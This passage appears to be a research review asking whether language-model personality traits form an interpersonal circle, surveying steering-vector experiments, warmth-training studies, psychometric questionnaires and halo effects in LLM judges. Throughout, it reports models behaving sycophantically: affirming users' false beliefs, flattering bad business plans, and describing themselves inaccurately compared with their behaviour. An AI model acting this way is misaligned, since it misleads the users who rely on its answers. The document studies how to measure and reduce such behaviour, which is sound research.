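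The interference isn't evidence for a circle either, because the researchers did not sort the pairs by angle. All 40 cases in which both traits weakened involved two steerable traits. The researchers took this as a sign that natural traits act as anchors, but a natural trait is high without steering, so it would drop less if the vectors interfered. The researchers also applied both vectors at full strength, which pushes the activations further than either vector would alone. Some pairs may have failed because the combined push was too strong, even if the traits were compatible. Repeating the test with the total strength held constant would help separate these explanations.

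### Rotating activations is not evidence of a circle

One steering method uses a circle directly. Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen introduced in 2025, rotates a model's activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. The researcher chooses two directions at right angles, p and q, and splits each activation into the part that lies in their plane and the part that does not. If the part in the plane has length r, the method replaces it with

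r (p cos θ + q sin θ)

and leaves the rest alone. Changing θ moves the activation around a circle without changing its length, so the researcher can choose a direction without also making the activation larger. Adding a vector usually changes both.

This circle comes from the method. Any two directions define a plane, and a researcher can rotate activations in that plane even if the directions are unrelated. For example, rotating halfway between warmth and a preference for short sentences might well produce warm, short replies, but that would not show that warmth and brevity belong to a circle of traits.

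Rotation supports a circle over independent axes only if the angles in between correspond to other traits. Suppose p is warmth and q is dominance. Turning the activation to 45 degrees should then make the model gregarious, and turning it to 135 degrees should make it arrogant. The researcher would have to score those traits separately, using descriptions that don't just combine the words "warm" and "dominant". Smooth control of warmth and dominance alone would fit independent axes equally well.

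### The missing experiment

None of these studies steered each of the eight octants and scored all eight each time. Such an experiment would test whether the traits form a circle much more directly than experiments on the Big Five can, and it would need only existing methods.

The researcher would extract a vector for each octant against a neutral baseline and scale all eight to the same length. Then they would steer with one vector at a time, at several strengths, and score the replies on every octant. This would produce an eight-by-eight table, with the intended effects in eight cells and spillover in the other 56. With four strengths and 40 questions, the experiment would need 1,280 steered replies and 10,240 scores.

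The researcher could then fit one formula to all 64 cells:

Δ(a, b) = c + s · cos(a − b) + e · q(a) · q(b)

Here s is the strength of the circle, e is the strength of the good-to-bad dimension, and the constant c accounts for anything that raises or lowers every score. The values of q should come from people's ratings of how desirable each octant is in an assistant, collected before anyone sees the steering results. If people judge desirability entirely by warmth, steering warmth will not distinguish the circle from the good-to-bad dimension, and the test will have to rely on the dominance rows.

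If the axes were independent, steering a trait would change only that trait and perhaps its opposite. If they were correlated, the formula would leave large differences unexplained. A circle also requires the table to be symmetrical, so steering warmth should change gregariousness as much as steering gregariousness changes warmth. Bhandari and colleagues' results for Mistral are far from symmetrical. Steering conscientiousness raised agreeableness by 2.0, but steering agreeableness raised conscientiousness by only 0.6.

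Several precautions would make the result easier to trust. The judge should score one octant at a time, without seeing the other scores, and people should check a sample of its scores. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much the scores change just from disturbing the model. The main analysis should use weak steering and questions on which the unsteered model scores near the middle of the scale, so that scores can rise or fall without reaching either end. The prompt should not give the model a personality, because a character description can override a steering vector.

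The questions should also call for full replies to realistic situations, such as someone presenting a bad business plan. A ninth column could score those replies for sycophancy, which would help show where sycophancy falls on the circle, if it belongs there.

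## Where sycophancy lies in relation to warmth and dominance

If sycophancy sits at 315 degrees on the interpersonal circle, making a model warmer should make it more sycophantic, and making it more dominant should make it less sycophantic by the same amount. Researchers need to measure both effects to locate it. If warmth raises sycophancy by 10 points and dominance lowers it by 10, the angle is 315 degrees. If dominance has no effect, the angle is 0, and if dominance also raises sycophancy by 10 points, the angle is 45. Nearly all the experiments so far vary only warmth, so they can at most place sycophancy somewhere in the warm half of the circle.

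### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people, making the style warmer without changing the content, and trained each model on the rewritten replies. They then compared each retrained model with the original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. In some conditions, the user also expressed a feeling or suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

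The warm models made more errors in every condition:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| question only | 7.4 |
| question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| question, with an emotion | 8.9 |
| question, with sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| question, with a false belief | 11 |
| question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

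Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The increase in errors given in the abstract, 10 to 30 percentage points, is well above most of these averages and presumably describes the worst cases.

Sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with the user can account for only about 4 points of the 11-point gap, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user had stated no belief. Even those 4 points may overstate the link between warmth and sycophancy. Users' false beliefs also raised the error rates of the original models, and the same general loss of accuracy adds more points when the error rate is already higher. On plain questions, warm training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5, which would add about 8 points to an error rate of 20% but 10 or 11 points to an error rate of 40%.

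Ibrahim and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments to rule out other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

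In the most important follow-up, the researchers controlled for the effect of retraining itself by training three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a "cold" style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, at least in these three larger models.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the circle. The cold replies were direct, concise and emotionally neutral, whereas the cold end of the interpersonal circle is unkind. Directness could also count as dominance. The warm rewriting added empathy, informality and validating language, and validation is already somewhat sycophantic. The two sets of replies may therefore have differed in submissiveness as well as warmth, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference caused the harm.

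### Warmth or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the loss of accuracy. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions, accuracy fell on average by 5.9 points with warm replies and 6.3 points with the original ones. They conclude that the models got worse mainly because the conversations were unlike the test questions.

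Both results could be correct. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may lose more of their abilities in retraining than larger ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on models with 32 billion parameters or more. One study's control also kept ChatGPT's original replies, while the other's used rewritten versions. Training a larger model on the original replies would help resolve the disagreement.

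Shi and colleagues also criticise the automatic score that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track warmth. When people chose the more empathetic of two replies, the score matched their choice in only 31% of pairs. But people also rated the retrained models' replies as warmer than the original models', so the training probably did make the models warmer.

The new study adds little about sycophancy itself. Its three models sided with the user on 94% to 96% of the 900 test questions before any retraining, so warm training could hardly have raised the rate.

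In a second experiment, which is more informative about honesty, Shi and colleagues trained the models on tasks closer to the tests, with replies that were either always warm or matched in tone to the task. They measured honesty by whether the models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With warm replies, honesty fell by 9 to 23 points. With matched tones, it fell by 6 and 8 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. But in the first experiment, models trained on warm replies were more honest than those trained on the original replies, so the effect of warmth seems to depend on what else is in the training data.

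### Steering against sycophancy also removes warmth

Retraining changes many things at once. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, instead extracted separate vectors for sycophancy and warmth from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They scored each trait by how often the model preferred the answer that showed it to the answer that did not:

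| Steering | Sycophancy (%) | Warmth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| both, after orthogonalization | 51.5 | 42.0 to 43.0 |

Steering the model against sycophancy reduced its warmth nearly as much as its sycophancy, but steering it towards warmth did not change its sycophancy. The angle between the sycophancy and warmth vectors can't explain this difference, because the angle is the same whichever vector is used for steering.

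The two scores may respond to steering at different rates, but this doesn't explain the result either. Let θ be the angle between the vectors, and suppose that the warmth score is k times as sensitive as the sycophancy score. Then, relative to the effect on the trait being steered, the spillover should be

from sycophancy to warmth: k · cos θ

from warmth to sycophancy: (1/k) · cos θ

Multiplying the two ratios cancels k and leaves cos² θ, which can't be negative. Here the first ratio is −35/−39, or .90, and the second is −0.5/4.5, or −.11, so their product is −.10.

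Noise could easily account for the negative sign. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test questions, so a change of −0.5 would be one question. If steering towards warmth had raised sycophancy by one point, the product would have been .20 and the angle about 63 degrees. An increase of two points would have given about 51 degrees. Because the warmth vector barely raised warmth, its effect on sycophancy can't determine the angle even to within an octant (45 degrees).

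Sycophancy also started at 85%, which left little room for a rise. The combined steering is a better test because sycophancy was then near the middle of the scale. Adding the warmth vector to the steering against sycophancy raised sycophancy from 46% to 51.5%, while warmth rose only from 26.5% to 30%. The rise in sycophancy is small, about 11 questions out of 200, but it suggests that warmth raises sycophancy in this model when there is room for it to rise.

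The warmth vector may also contain less sycophancy than ordinary warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues built it from 1,000 sets of replies. Within each set, the facts and the degree of agreement stayed constant, and only the manner varied, from very cold to very warm. In 503 of the sets, the replies had to contradict the user, and an automated review found none that endorsed the user's belief. The sycophancy vector had no such control for warmth. Agreeable answers are usually friendly too, so subtracting this vector could remove friendliness along with agreement. That would make the spillover lopsided whatever the angle between the traits.

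Orthogonalization recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth, but the reason is unclear. The method converts the activations to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, shifts them and converts them back. According to the published formulas, adding a fixed amount along one of these axes moves the activations exactly as adding the original vector would. Yet the version that adds a fixed amount raised warmth from 30% to 42%, perhaps because the steps differed in size. Even with orthogonalization, the model was much less warm than without steering.

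### Taking the positive emotion out of compliance

In July 2026, researchers tested which part of a warm manner leads to sycophancy. They extracted emotion vectors from short stories, as in the emotion studies described earlier, and averaged some of them into a positive-emotion direction (happy, loving and proud) and a compliance direction (approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing). They steered Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B with these directions. Another language model judged whether the replies to 100 prompts, including some about bad business ideas, validated a false or doubtful claim.

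Without steering, Qwen and Gemma gave sycophantic replies about 20% and 17% of the time. Steering toward either positive emotion or compliance raised the rate, and compliance raised it to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. But the two directions overlapped, with a similarity of .74 in Qwen and .72 in Gemma. When the positive-emotion part was removed from compliance, stronger steering with the remainder lowered sycophancy, and the replies stayed warm. Positive emotion still raised sycophancy after its compliance part was removed.

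This is hard to explain if sycophancy is simply the sum of warmth and submission. If positive emotion stands for warmth, at 0 degrees, and compliance lies in the plane of the circle on the submissive side, their similarity of .74 puts compliance at about 318 degrees, almost exactly the 315 degrees guessed for sycophancy. Removing the warmth from compliance leaves pure submission, at 270 degrees. If sycophancy is at 315 degrees, steering towards 270 should raise it as much as steering towards warmth does, but it did not.

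The evidence that sycophancy fell is weaker than the evidence that it did not rise. In Qwen, the rate went from about 20% without steering to about 18% at the end, a drop smaller than the standard error of about 4 points for 100 prompts.

The decomposition also depends on what the two directions represent. The leftover part of compliance is whatever distinguishes a people-pleasing character from a happy one, which need not be submission. The researchers also extracted vectors for "submissive" and "deferential", and neither was closely aligned with the compliance group. Positive emotion is also not the same as warmth, because pride and happiness can be excited as well as friendly, and raising arousal made Llama more sycophantic in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The stories describe how characters feel, so the vectors may not match how an assistant defers to a user. Steering shows that a direction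 can change sycophancy, but not that the model uses that direction when it flatters someone unprompted.

The most useful finding for developers is that the tone stayed warm without sycophancy rising. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that suppressing positive emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered sycophancy but made the model harsher. This trade-off appeared only partly in Qwen and not at all in Gemma.

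### Building sycophancy from other traits

Sycophancy might be some other mixture of traits if it is not warmth plus submission. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six HEXACO factors in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion, and it had little or no relation to conscientiousness, openness or emotionality.

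This result also fits the 315-degree position poorly. In human ratings, extraversion is almost at a right angle to that position, while agreeableness is very close to it. Together with the July experiment, the result suggests that sycophancy in models may have more to do with enthusiasm than with giving way, but the evidence is weak because the models are tiny and the study did not steer them.

The sycophancy vector was also related to honesty-humility. This is odd, because people who score *low* on that factor tend to flatter others to get what they want. The researchers suggest that modesty, a part of that factor, may explain the link. They also propose five combinations of traits that could produce sycophancy, but did not test them. One combines flexibility, liveliness and a lack of fairness, and another combines gentleness, dependence and a lack of diligence.

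In *Gotta Catch them all*, the same three researchers, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), took the idea further by prompting Gemma 2 9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Going by what these motives mean in humans, they would fall at different points on the circle. Warm accommodation would be around 315 to 0 degrees, and avoiding conflict closer to 270. Winning approval takes liveliness, which suggests 45 degrees, but it also takes insincerity, and the circle has no axis for that.

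The three types of sycophancy were hard to tell apart from the replies. A language model that read them identified approval-seeking correctly 72% of the time, but conflict avoidance only 19% of the time. Inside the model that wrote the replies, the types were perfectly separable from layer 14 onwards. This is weak evidence that the types themselves differ, because each had its own system prompt, and different prompts would leave different traces anyway. The types were still 97% separable when situations created the pressure without such a prompt, but the situations also differed between types and could explain the separation.

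All three types shared one dominant direction and differed in smaller ways. This overlap is also partly by design, since the recipe for each type included flexibility. Even so, it may explain why a single sycophancy vector can work reasonably well without showing which kind of sycophancy it changes. Jain and colleagues did not test whether steering can turn one type into another.

### Agreement, praise and truth

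Sycophancy can also be divided by what the model does. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise and compared both with genuine agreement. They found a distinct direction for each of the three in several models, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others.

The distinction between agreement and praise matters for the developer, whose assistant might praise a bad business plan without saying anything false about it. Most of the evidence on warmth concerns agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly measured agreement with false claims, and Ogasawara and colleagues measured agreement with opinions, so an assistant could pass both tests and still flatter users.

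A deeper problem is that the circle cannot distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. Suppose that two users each describe a plan, one good and one bad, and the assistant warmly tells both that the plan is excellent. The two replies are equally warm and equally deferential, so they have the same position on the circle, but only the praise for the bad plan is sycophantic. The difference lies in the quality of the plans, which warmth and dominance do not measure.

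Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a sycophantic reply may be factually correct, as when a flatterer mentions only the strengths of a piece of work. They distinguish sycophancy about information, about judgements and about feelings, and only questions of information have clear right answers. In all three kinds, the reply depends more on what would please the user than on the merits of the case.

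The ELEPHANT benchmark tests this kind of dependence. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), it presents the same conflict from each side's point of view and checks whether the model tells both people they are in the right. Either verdict might be defensible alone, but not both. The sycophancy appears only when someone compares the two replies, whereas a position on the circle describes one reply at a time.

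Without such a comparison, a sycophancy score can partly measure warmth. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that warmth and rapport overlap with some of what ELEPHANT measures. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people tend to see empathy and sycophancy in the same replies, even when nobody has trained the model to be warm. If a judge does the same, sycophancy will appear close to warmth on the circle partly because of how the judge scores it.

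Testing both true and false claims also helps to separate two changes that look alike in most tests. Suppose that a model endorses 95% of users' correct claims and 20% of their false ones. If it becomes more submissive, it should endorse more of both, perhaps 99% and 40%. If it becomes worse at telling true from false, it might endorse 85% and 40%. A test with only false claims would show the same rise from 20% to 40% in both cases. Ibrahim and colleagues added only false beliefs to their questions, so they could not separate the two changes. However, their warm models also made more mistakes on trivia and medical questions when the user had stated no belief, which submission can't explain.

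If sycophancy has a component outside the plane of warmth and dominance, a developer can remove sycophancy while keeping more of the warmth. If sycophancy lies entirely in the plane, at 315 degrees, removing it from the warmth vector leaves half of the warmth. If half of sycophancy's squared length lay along a separate truth-related direction, three quarters of the warmth would remain.

### How little is known about dominance

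None of these experiments steered a model towards dominance and measured its sycophancy. The indirect evidence is slight and mixed.

Studies of agreeableness do not settle where sycophancy lies. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), for example, examines whether agreeableness predicts sycophancy in models that play a character. Agreeableness mixes warmth with submission, so a strong link would be compatible with sycophancy at either 315 degrees (warm and submissive) or 0 degrees (warm only).

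Ibrahim and colleagues report one result that favours placing sycophancy on the submissive side. When users expressed admiration or deference, training models to be warm raised their error rate by 5.2 points instead of 7.4. By the principle of complementarity, a deferential user invites a more dominant reply, and a more dominant model should contradict users more readily. But the users in this comparison stated no false beliefs, so the errors were not sycophancy in the narrow sense. Ibrahim and colleagues also don't report the opposite effect when users placed themselves above the model.

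Another hint comes from Shi and colleagues' second experiment, whose training data included prompts that tempt a model to agree, answered either warmly or firmly. In the Llama model, training with firm answers reduced agreement with the user from 96% to 90%, while training with warm answers left it unchanged. The firm version of Qwen agreed slightly less often than the warm one, and the two versions of the third model agreed equally often. Firmness is close to dominance, but a firm answer to such a prompt probably also contains more disagreement than a warm one, so the models may have learned to disagree rather than to be dominant.

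But two findings suggest that submission matters less than the guess requires. Sycophancy is similar to extraversion, and compliance did not raise sycophancy once the positive emotion was gone. The July researchers already have vectors for "submissive" and "deferential" in two fairly large models. Steering with those vectors in both directions, and scoring replies to both true and false claims, would measure the effect of dominance much more directly.

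## Evidence from questionnaires and scored conversations with models

Psychologists found the interpersonal circle by giving people questionnaires and correlating the answers. To run the same test on language models, researchers would give the eight octant scales to several dozen models, treat each model as a respondent, and check whether the 28 correlations between scales fall as the scales get farther apart on the circle. Researchers do not seem to have done this yet with a full interpersonal inventory such as Wiggins's adjectives. They have given models many other questionnaires, but the answers often depend more on the wording of the questions than on the model's traits.

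### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its effect in people.

Questionnaires can detect the bias with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's average answers as

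forward items = θ + b

reverse items = 2m − θ + b

where θ is the trait, b is the response bias and m is the middle of the scale. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, the two averages correlate negatively across respondents. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation r is positive. The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Answers to oppositely worded items had correlations between −.69 and −.82 in people but between +.61 and +.81 in models. Bias towards agreeing or disagreeing regardless of an item's content therefore accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Five models gave every item the same rating. Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing,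 so the bias isn't simply a habit of pleasing the questioner. Over a wider set of tests, its average size was .48 for models with public weights, .23 for proprietary models and .09 for the average person.

The models' scores cluster near the middle of the scales, which suggests that the small share left for traits isn't just a result of models having similar personalities. Developers train most models to be assistants, so if similarity were the explanation, we would expect scores near the agreeable and calm ends.

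The bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 scales and behavioural tasks, models answered more consistently when fewer items were reverse-keyed, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 in people.

A bias of this kind would make a circle harder to see in the correlations. Suppose that agreement bias accounts for 85% of the differences between models on each octant scale and a perfect circle accounts for the other 15%. The correlations would be .96 between neighbouring scales, .85 at 90 degrees, .74 at 135 degrees and .70 between opposites, so models that scored high on warmth would also tend to score high on coldness. The correlations would still fall with distance around the circle, however, and subtracting each model's average from its eight scores would remove the bias, just as it removed general distress from the inventory of interpersonal problems.

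### Good answers and claims of inner life

Subtracting the average does not remove a tendency to give socially desirable answers, which can then look like real warmth.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for common patterns in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The largest component of these scores explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. Judging by human ratings of 289 items, models at one end of the largest component more readily endorsed statements about inner experience, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. The researchers call this component the Pinocchio dimension.

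This component is partly a general evaluative factor, but claiming to have feelings is not plainly good or bad. The six properties that people rated, including desirability and inner-life content, explained only 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items were related to the component. None of the six measures a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, so the component may also partly reflect agreement bias. Reducing each questionnaire to a single score probably also favours one broad dimension, because it discards anything else the questionnaire measures.

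### Do human factors reappear in models?

Comparing models with people requires measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire item has to relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025) uses a personality test to illustrate how this fails for language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar failure when 37 models stood in for human survey respondents. Scales that are distinct in people's answers collapsed into a single direction in the models' answers. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, ten of the models matched the human factors no better than shuffled items could, although this might have passed as a match under the conventional cut-off of .85.

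Human traits may be the wrong ones to ask models about. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests. The answers of 25 models yielded five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

None of these factors is plain warmth. Deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement) and boldness (being confident and opinionated) came out as separate factors, although they sound like the two ends of the dominance axis. If they were exact opposites, as the circle suggests, they would normally have formed a single factor. This is only modest evidence against the circle, because the items also covered other behaviour and 25 models are few for such an analysis. The factors replicated well in separate halves of the data,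 but the overall fit was poor (CFI = .646).

### What models claim and what they do

Contreras also checked the models' answers against their behaviour by having 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies on the same five factors. These ratings correlated with the models' self-descriptions at only .09 on average, though the correlation for verbosity was .40. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

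*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap with the Big Five. When 11 models answered in assigned personas, their answers were as consistent as people's but predicted behaviour at only about .06 to .07. Even if questionnaire answers formed a perfect circle, they would therefore be weak evidence of how an assistant treats its users.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, read traits from a model's activations instead. They average the activations separately for prompts that encourage a trait, discourage it or do neither, then measure how far the neutral average lies along the line from the discouraging average to the encouraging one. If it lies 60% of the way, and a judge scores the two ends at 20 and 90, the model's score is 20 + 0.6 × 70, or 62.

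This method's scores vary less than a questionnaire's when the wording changes. But it measures each trait along its own line and does not correct for overlap between the lines. If the warmth and sycophancy vectors point in similar directions, a model that becomes more sycophantic will also get a higher warmth score.

### When one judge scores every trait

Language models can score replies reasonably accurately. In Contreras's study, their ratings correlated with people's at .51 on average. But a judge can also introduce correlations between trait scores, just as a teacher who likes an essay may mark its spelling, argument and style all too generously. Psychologists have studied this halo effect in human raters since 1920.

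*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 models that graded 977 Brazilian school essays on five criteria. After accounting for essay quality and how severely each judge graded, scores on different criteria still correlated at .26 on average, and at .49 for the judge with the strongest effect. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate request, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges score one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects.

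Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human raters, so people are not necessarily better at avoiding it. Halo may be much larger in other settings. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations above .93 between factors that were supposed to be distinct.

Essay criteria all describe good qualities, so a halo raises all the correlations between them. Interpersonal traits include undesirable ones, so a halo can hide or exaggerate a real link between traits. For example, a judge's overall liking for a reply might raise its warmth score and lower its sycophancy score by the same amount. A halo strong enough to make two unrelated virtues correlate at .31 would then cancel a true correlation of .45 between warmth and sycophancy. If the judge liked replies that flatter the user, the same halo would raise both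 scores and increase the correlation to .62.

Developers can test a judge by editing the replies it scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality it is supposed to measure, and otherwise keep it. For example, changing "you might want to check the costs" to "check the costs" should raise a reply's dominance score and have little effect on its warmth score.

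*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that judges' scores also change when researchers reverse the numbering of a scale's descriptions. A Qwen judge with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion on four of five benchmarks, so larger models are not always safer. A developer could score replies with both numberings and compare the results.

### Systems that already use these axes

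*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* describes a virtual patient for medical training, built on the interpersonal circle. A language model scores each of the user's messages for warmth and dominance, and these scores move the patient among five levels of warmth and five of dominance, each with its own prompt. The researchers treat the two axes as independent and never score the traits between them. The system therefore assumes the circle but can't test it, since it would work the same way if warmth and dominance were two unrelated scales.

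Their check of the scoring is more informative. Three experts rated 109 German messages on each axis, and the researchers compared several models' ratings with the experts' median. On an 11-point scale, GPT-4.1 mini, which they used in their user study, was off by 1.0 to 1.5 points on warmth but by 2.6 to 2.7 on dominance. The experts agreed about equally well on both axes, so ambiguous messages are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Llama 3.3 70B was off by 1.1 points on dominance with a short prompt and by 2.0 with a longer one. A model that scores dominance this badly could make a real circle look like a single axis of warmth.

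In the study, 40 people talked to a simulated patient who started out dominant and uncooperative. The system links the patient's warmth to the user's by design, so the fact that the patient grew warmer when treated warmly is weaker evidence of complementarity than how the users behaved. They were somewhat submissive towards the dominant patient at first, as the theory predicts, but most then settled at a moderate level.

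*Seamless Interaction* (2025) uses the circle to write instructions for two-person conversations, such as one telling a citizen to approach a council member in a humble, unassuming way. Like *PsychAdapter*, it assumes that traits are arranged in a circle.

Work on warmth and competence does not test the circle either. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied how three small models represent the people who write to them. They had each model write messages from users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained one classifier to detect warmth in the model's activations and another to detect competence. Both worked well. But the researchers had paired every warmth trait with every competence trait, which made the two unrelated in the data, so we can't tell from the results whether models link them. They also counted "dominating" as a sign of competence, which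 mixes competence with dominance.

In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) come closer to a test, although they used the Big Five. They simulated 1,000 conversations between each of seven chatbots and users with strong personalities, and gave the chatbots a questionnaire before and after. They then correlated each user trait with the change in each chatbot trait.

The chatbots tended to become more like their users, with correlations averaging .38 for agreeableness and .31 for extraversion. Complementarity instead predicts that an extraverted user should make the chatbot more agreeable and hardly change its extraversion, because the two traits are mirror images across the warmth axis in Markey and Markey's data. The chatbots seem to have copied the user's dominance rather than giving way to it. However, they answered the second questionnaire with the whole conversation in view,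 so their answers may have changed more than their behaviour would.

### Scoring a profile on the circle

If a developer has scores for all eight octants, circumplex scoring reduces them to four numbers. Call the score at angle a s(a). The steps are:

1. Average the eight scores. This is the profile's elevation.
2. Multiply each score by cos a, add up the results and divide by 4. This gives the warmth coordinate, W.
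3. Do the same with sin a to get the dominance coordinate, D.
4. Calculate the amplitude, √(W² + D²), which measures how strongly the profile leans in one direction.
5. Find the angle of the point (W, D), which is the direction in which the profile leans.
6. Calculate the fit, which is the share of the variation among the eight scores that a cosine wave explains. It equals 4 × amplitude² divided by the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their average.

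Here are two invented assistants, each scored from 0 to 10:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° warm | 9 | 8 |
| 45° gregarious | 7 | 5 |
| 90° dominant | 3 | 2 |
| 135° vindictive | 1 | 4 |
| 180° cold | 1 | 7 |
| 225° avoidant | 3 | 4 |
| 270° unassertive | 5 | 2 |
| 315° exploitable | 8 | 5 |
| **Elevation** | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **Amplitude** | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| **Angle** | 345° | 0°, not meaningful |
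| **Fit** | .98 | .05 |

For assistant A, the two coordinates are

W = [9 − 1 + .71 × (7 + 8 − 1 − 3)] / 4 = 3.94

D = [3 − 5 + .71 × (7 + 1 − 3 − 8)] / 4 = −1.03

The amplitude is therefore 4.1 and the angle is about 345 degrees, so Assistant A is clearly warm and slightly submissive. The fit of .98 means these numbers describe its eight scores well.

Assistant B might be one that is friendly to friendly users and hostile to hostile ones. Its angle of 0 degrees corresponds to pure warmth, although cold is its second highest score. The angle is also very unstable. It would jump to 180 degrees if the gregarious and exploitable scores each fell by one point and the vindictive and avoidant scores each rose by one. The developer should report B's eight scores without an angle and score its replies to friendly and hostile users separately.

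A common rule is to interpret the angle only if the fit is at least .70. This limit is sensible because eight random scores from a bell curve would reach it only about 5% of the time. But a nearly flat profile can pass by luck, so the amplitude also has to be large compared with the noise in the scores.

The method handles agreement bias and overly generous judges well, because both raise all eight scores equally and change only the elevation. A preference for desirable traits is more of a problem. It can produce a perfect cosine wave at 0 degrees, whatever the assistant is really like, if it raises each octant's score in proportion to that octant's warmth. Evidence that traits form a circle therefore has to come from the tests of circular structure described earlier, not from a good fit for one assistant.

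### Three ways to evaluate an assistant

A developer who has trained an assistant to be warmer may want to know what else changed. The simplest evaluation scores each trait on its own scale. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to control a chatbot's personality. Its 60 participants adjusted the chatbot with eight sliders, including decency and subservience, and could move only one per turn so that the researchers could separate the effects. But moving one slider at a time does not keep the chatbot's other traits constant. Raising decency, for example, might also make the chatbot more subservient.

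A full spillover table would reveal this, whether or not the traits form a circle. But the table can miss side effects on traits it leaves out, and it can show false spillover if the judge's scores have a strong halo effect.

Octant scoring covers the interpersonal plane systematically, so it would reveal a drift towards the exploitable position even if the developer had not looked for one. Truthfulness and competence need separate measures because they have no place on the circle. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* shows that models trained to be warmer made more factual errors, which an octant profile would not record.

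| Design | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Separate scales, scoring only the trait that was changed | all side effects on other traits |
| Separate scales with a full spillover table | side effects on traits outside the list, and whether the judge caused the spillover |
| Octant scoring with separate measures of truthfulness and competence | other traits outside the plane, such as curiosity, and differences between users that cancel out in the average |

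Truthfulness and competence should be measured with questions that have known answers and tasks that have checkable results. If the judge that scores warmth also rates how truthful a reply sounds, the halo effect can link the two scores again. Sycophancy needs a separate test in which the model assesses both good and bad business plans, because an octant profile can't distinguish deserved praise from flattery.
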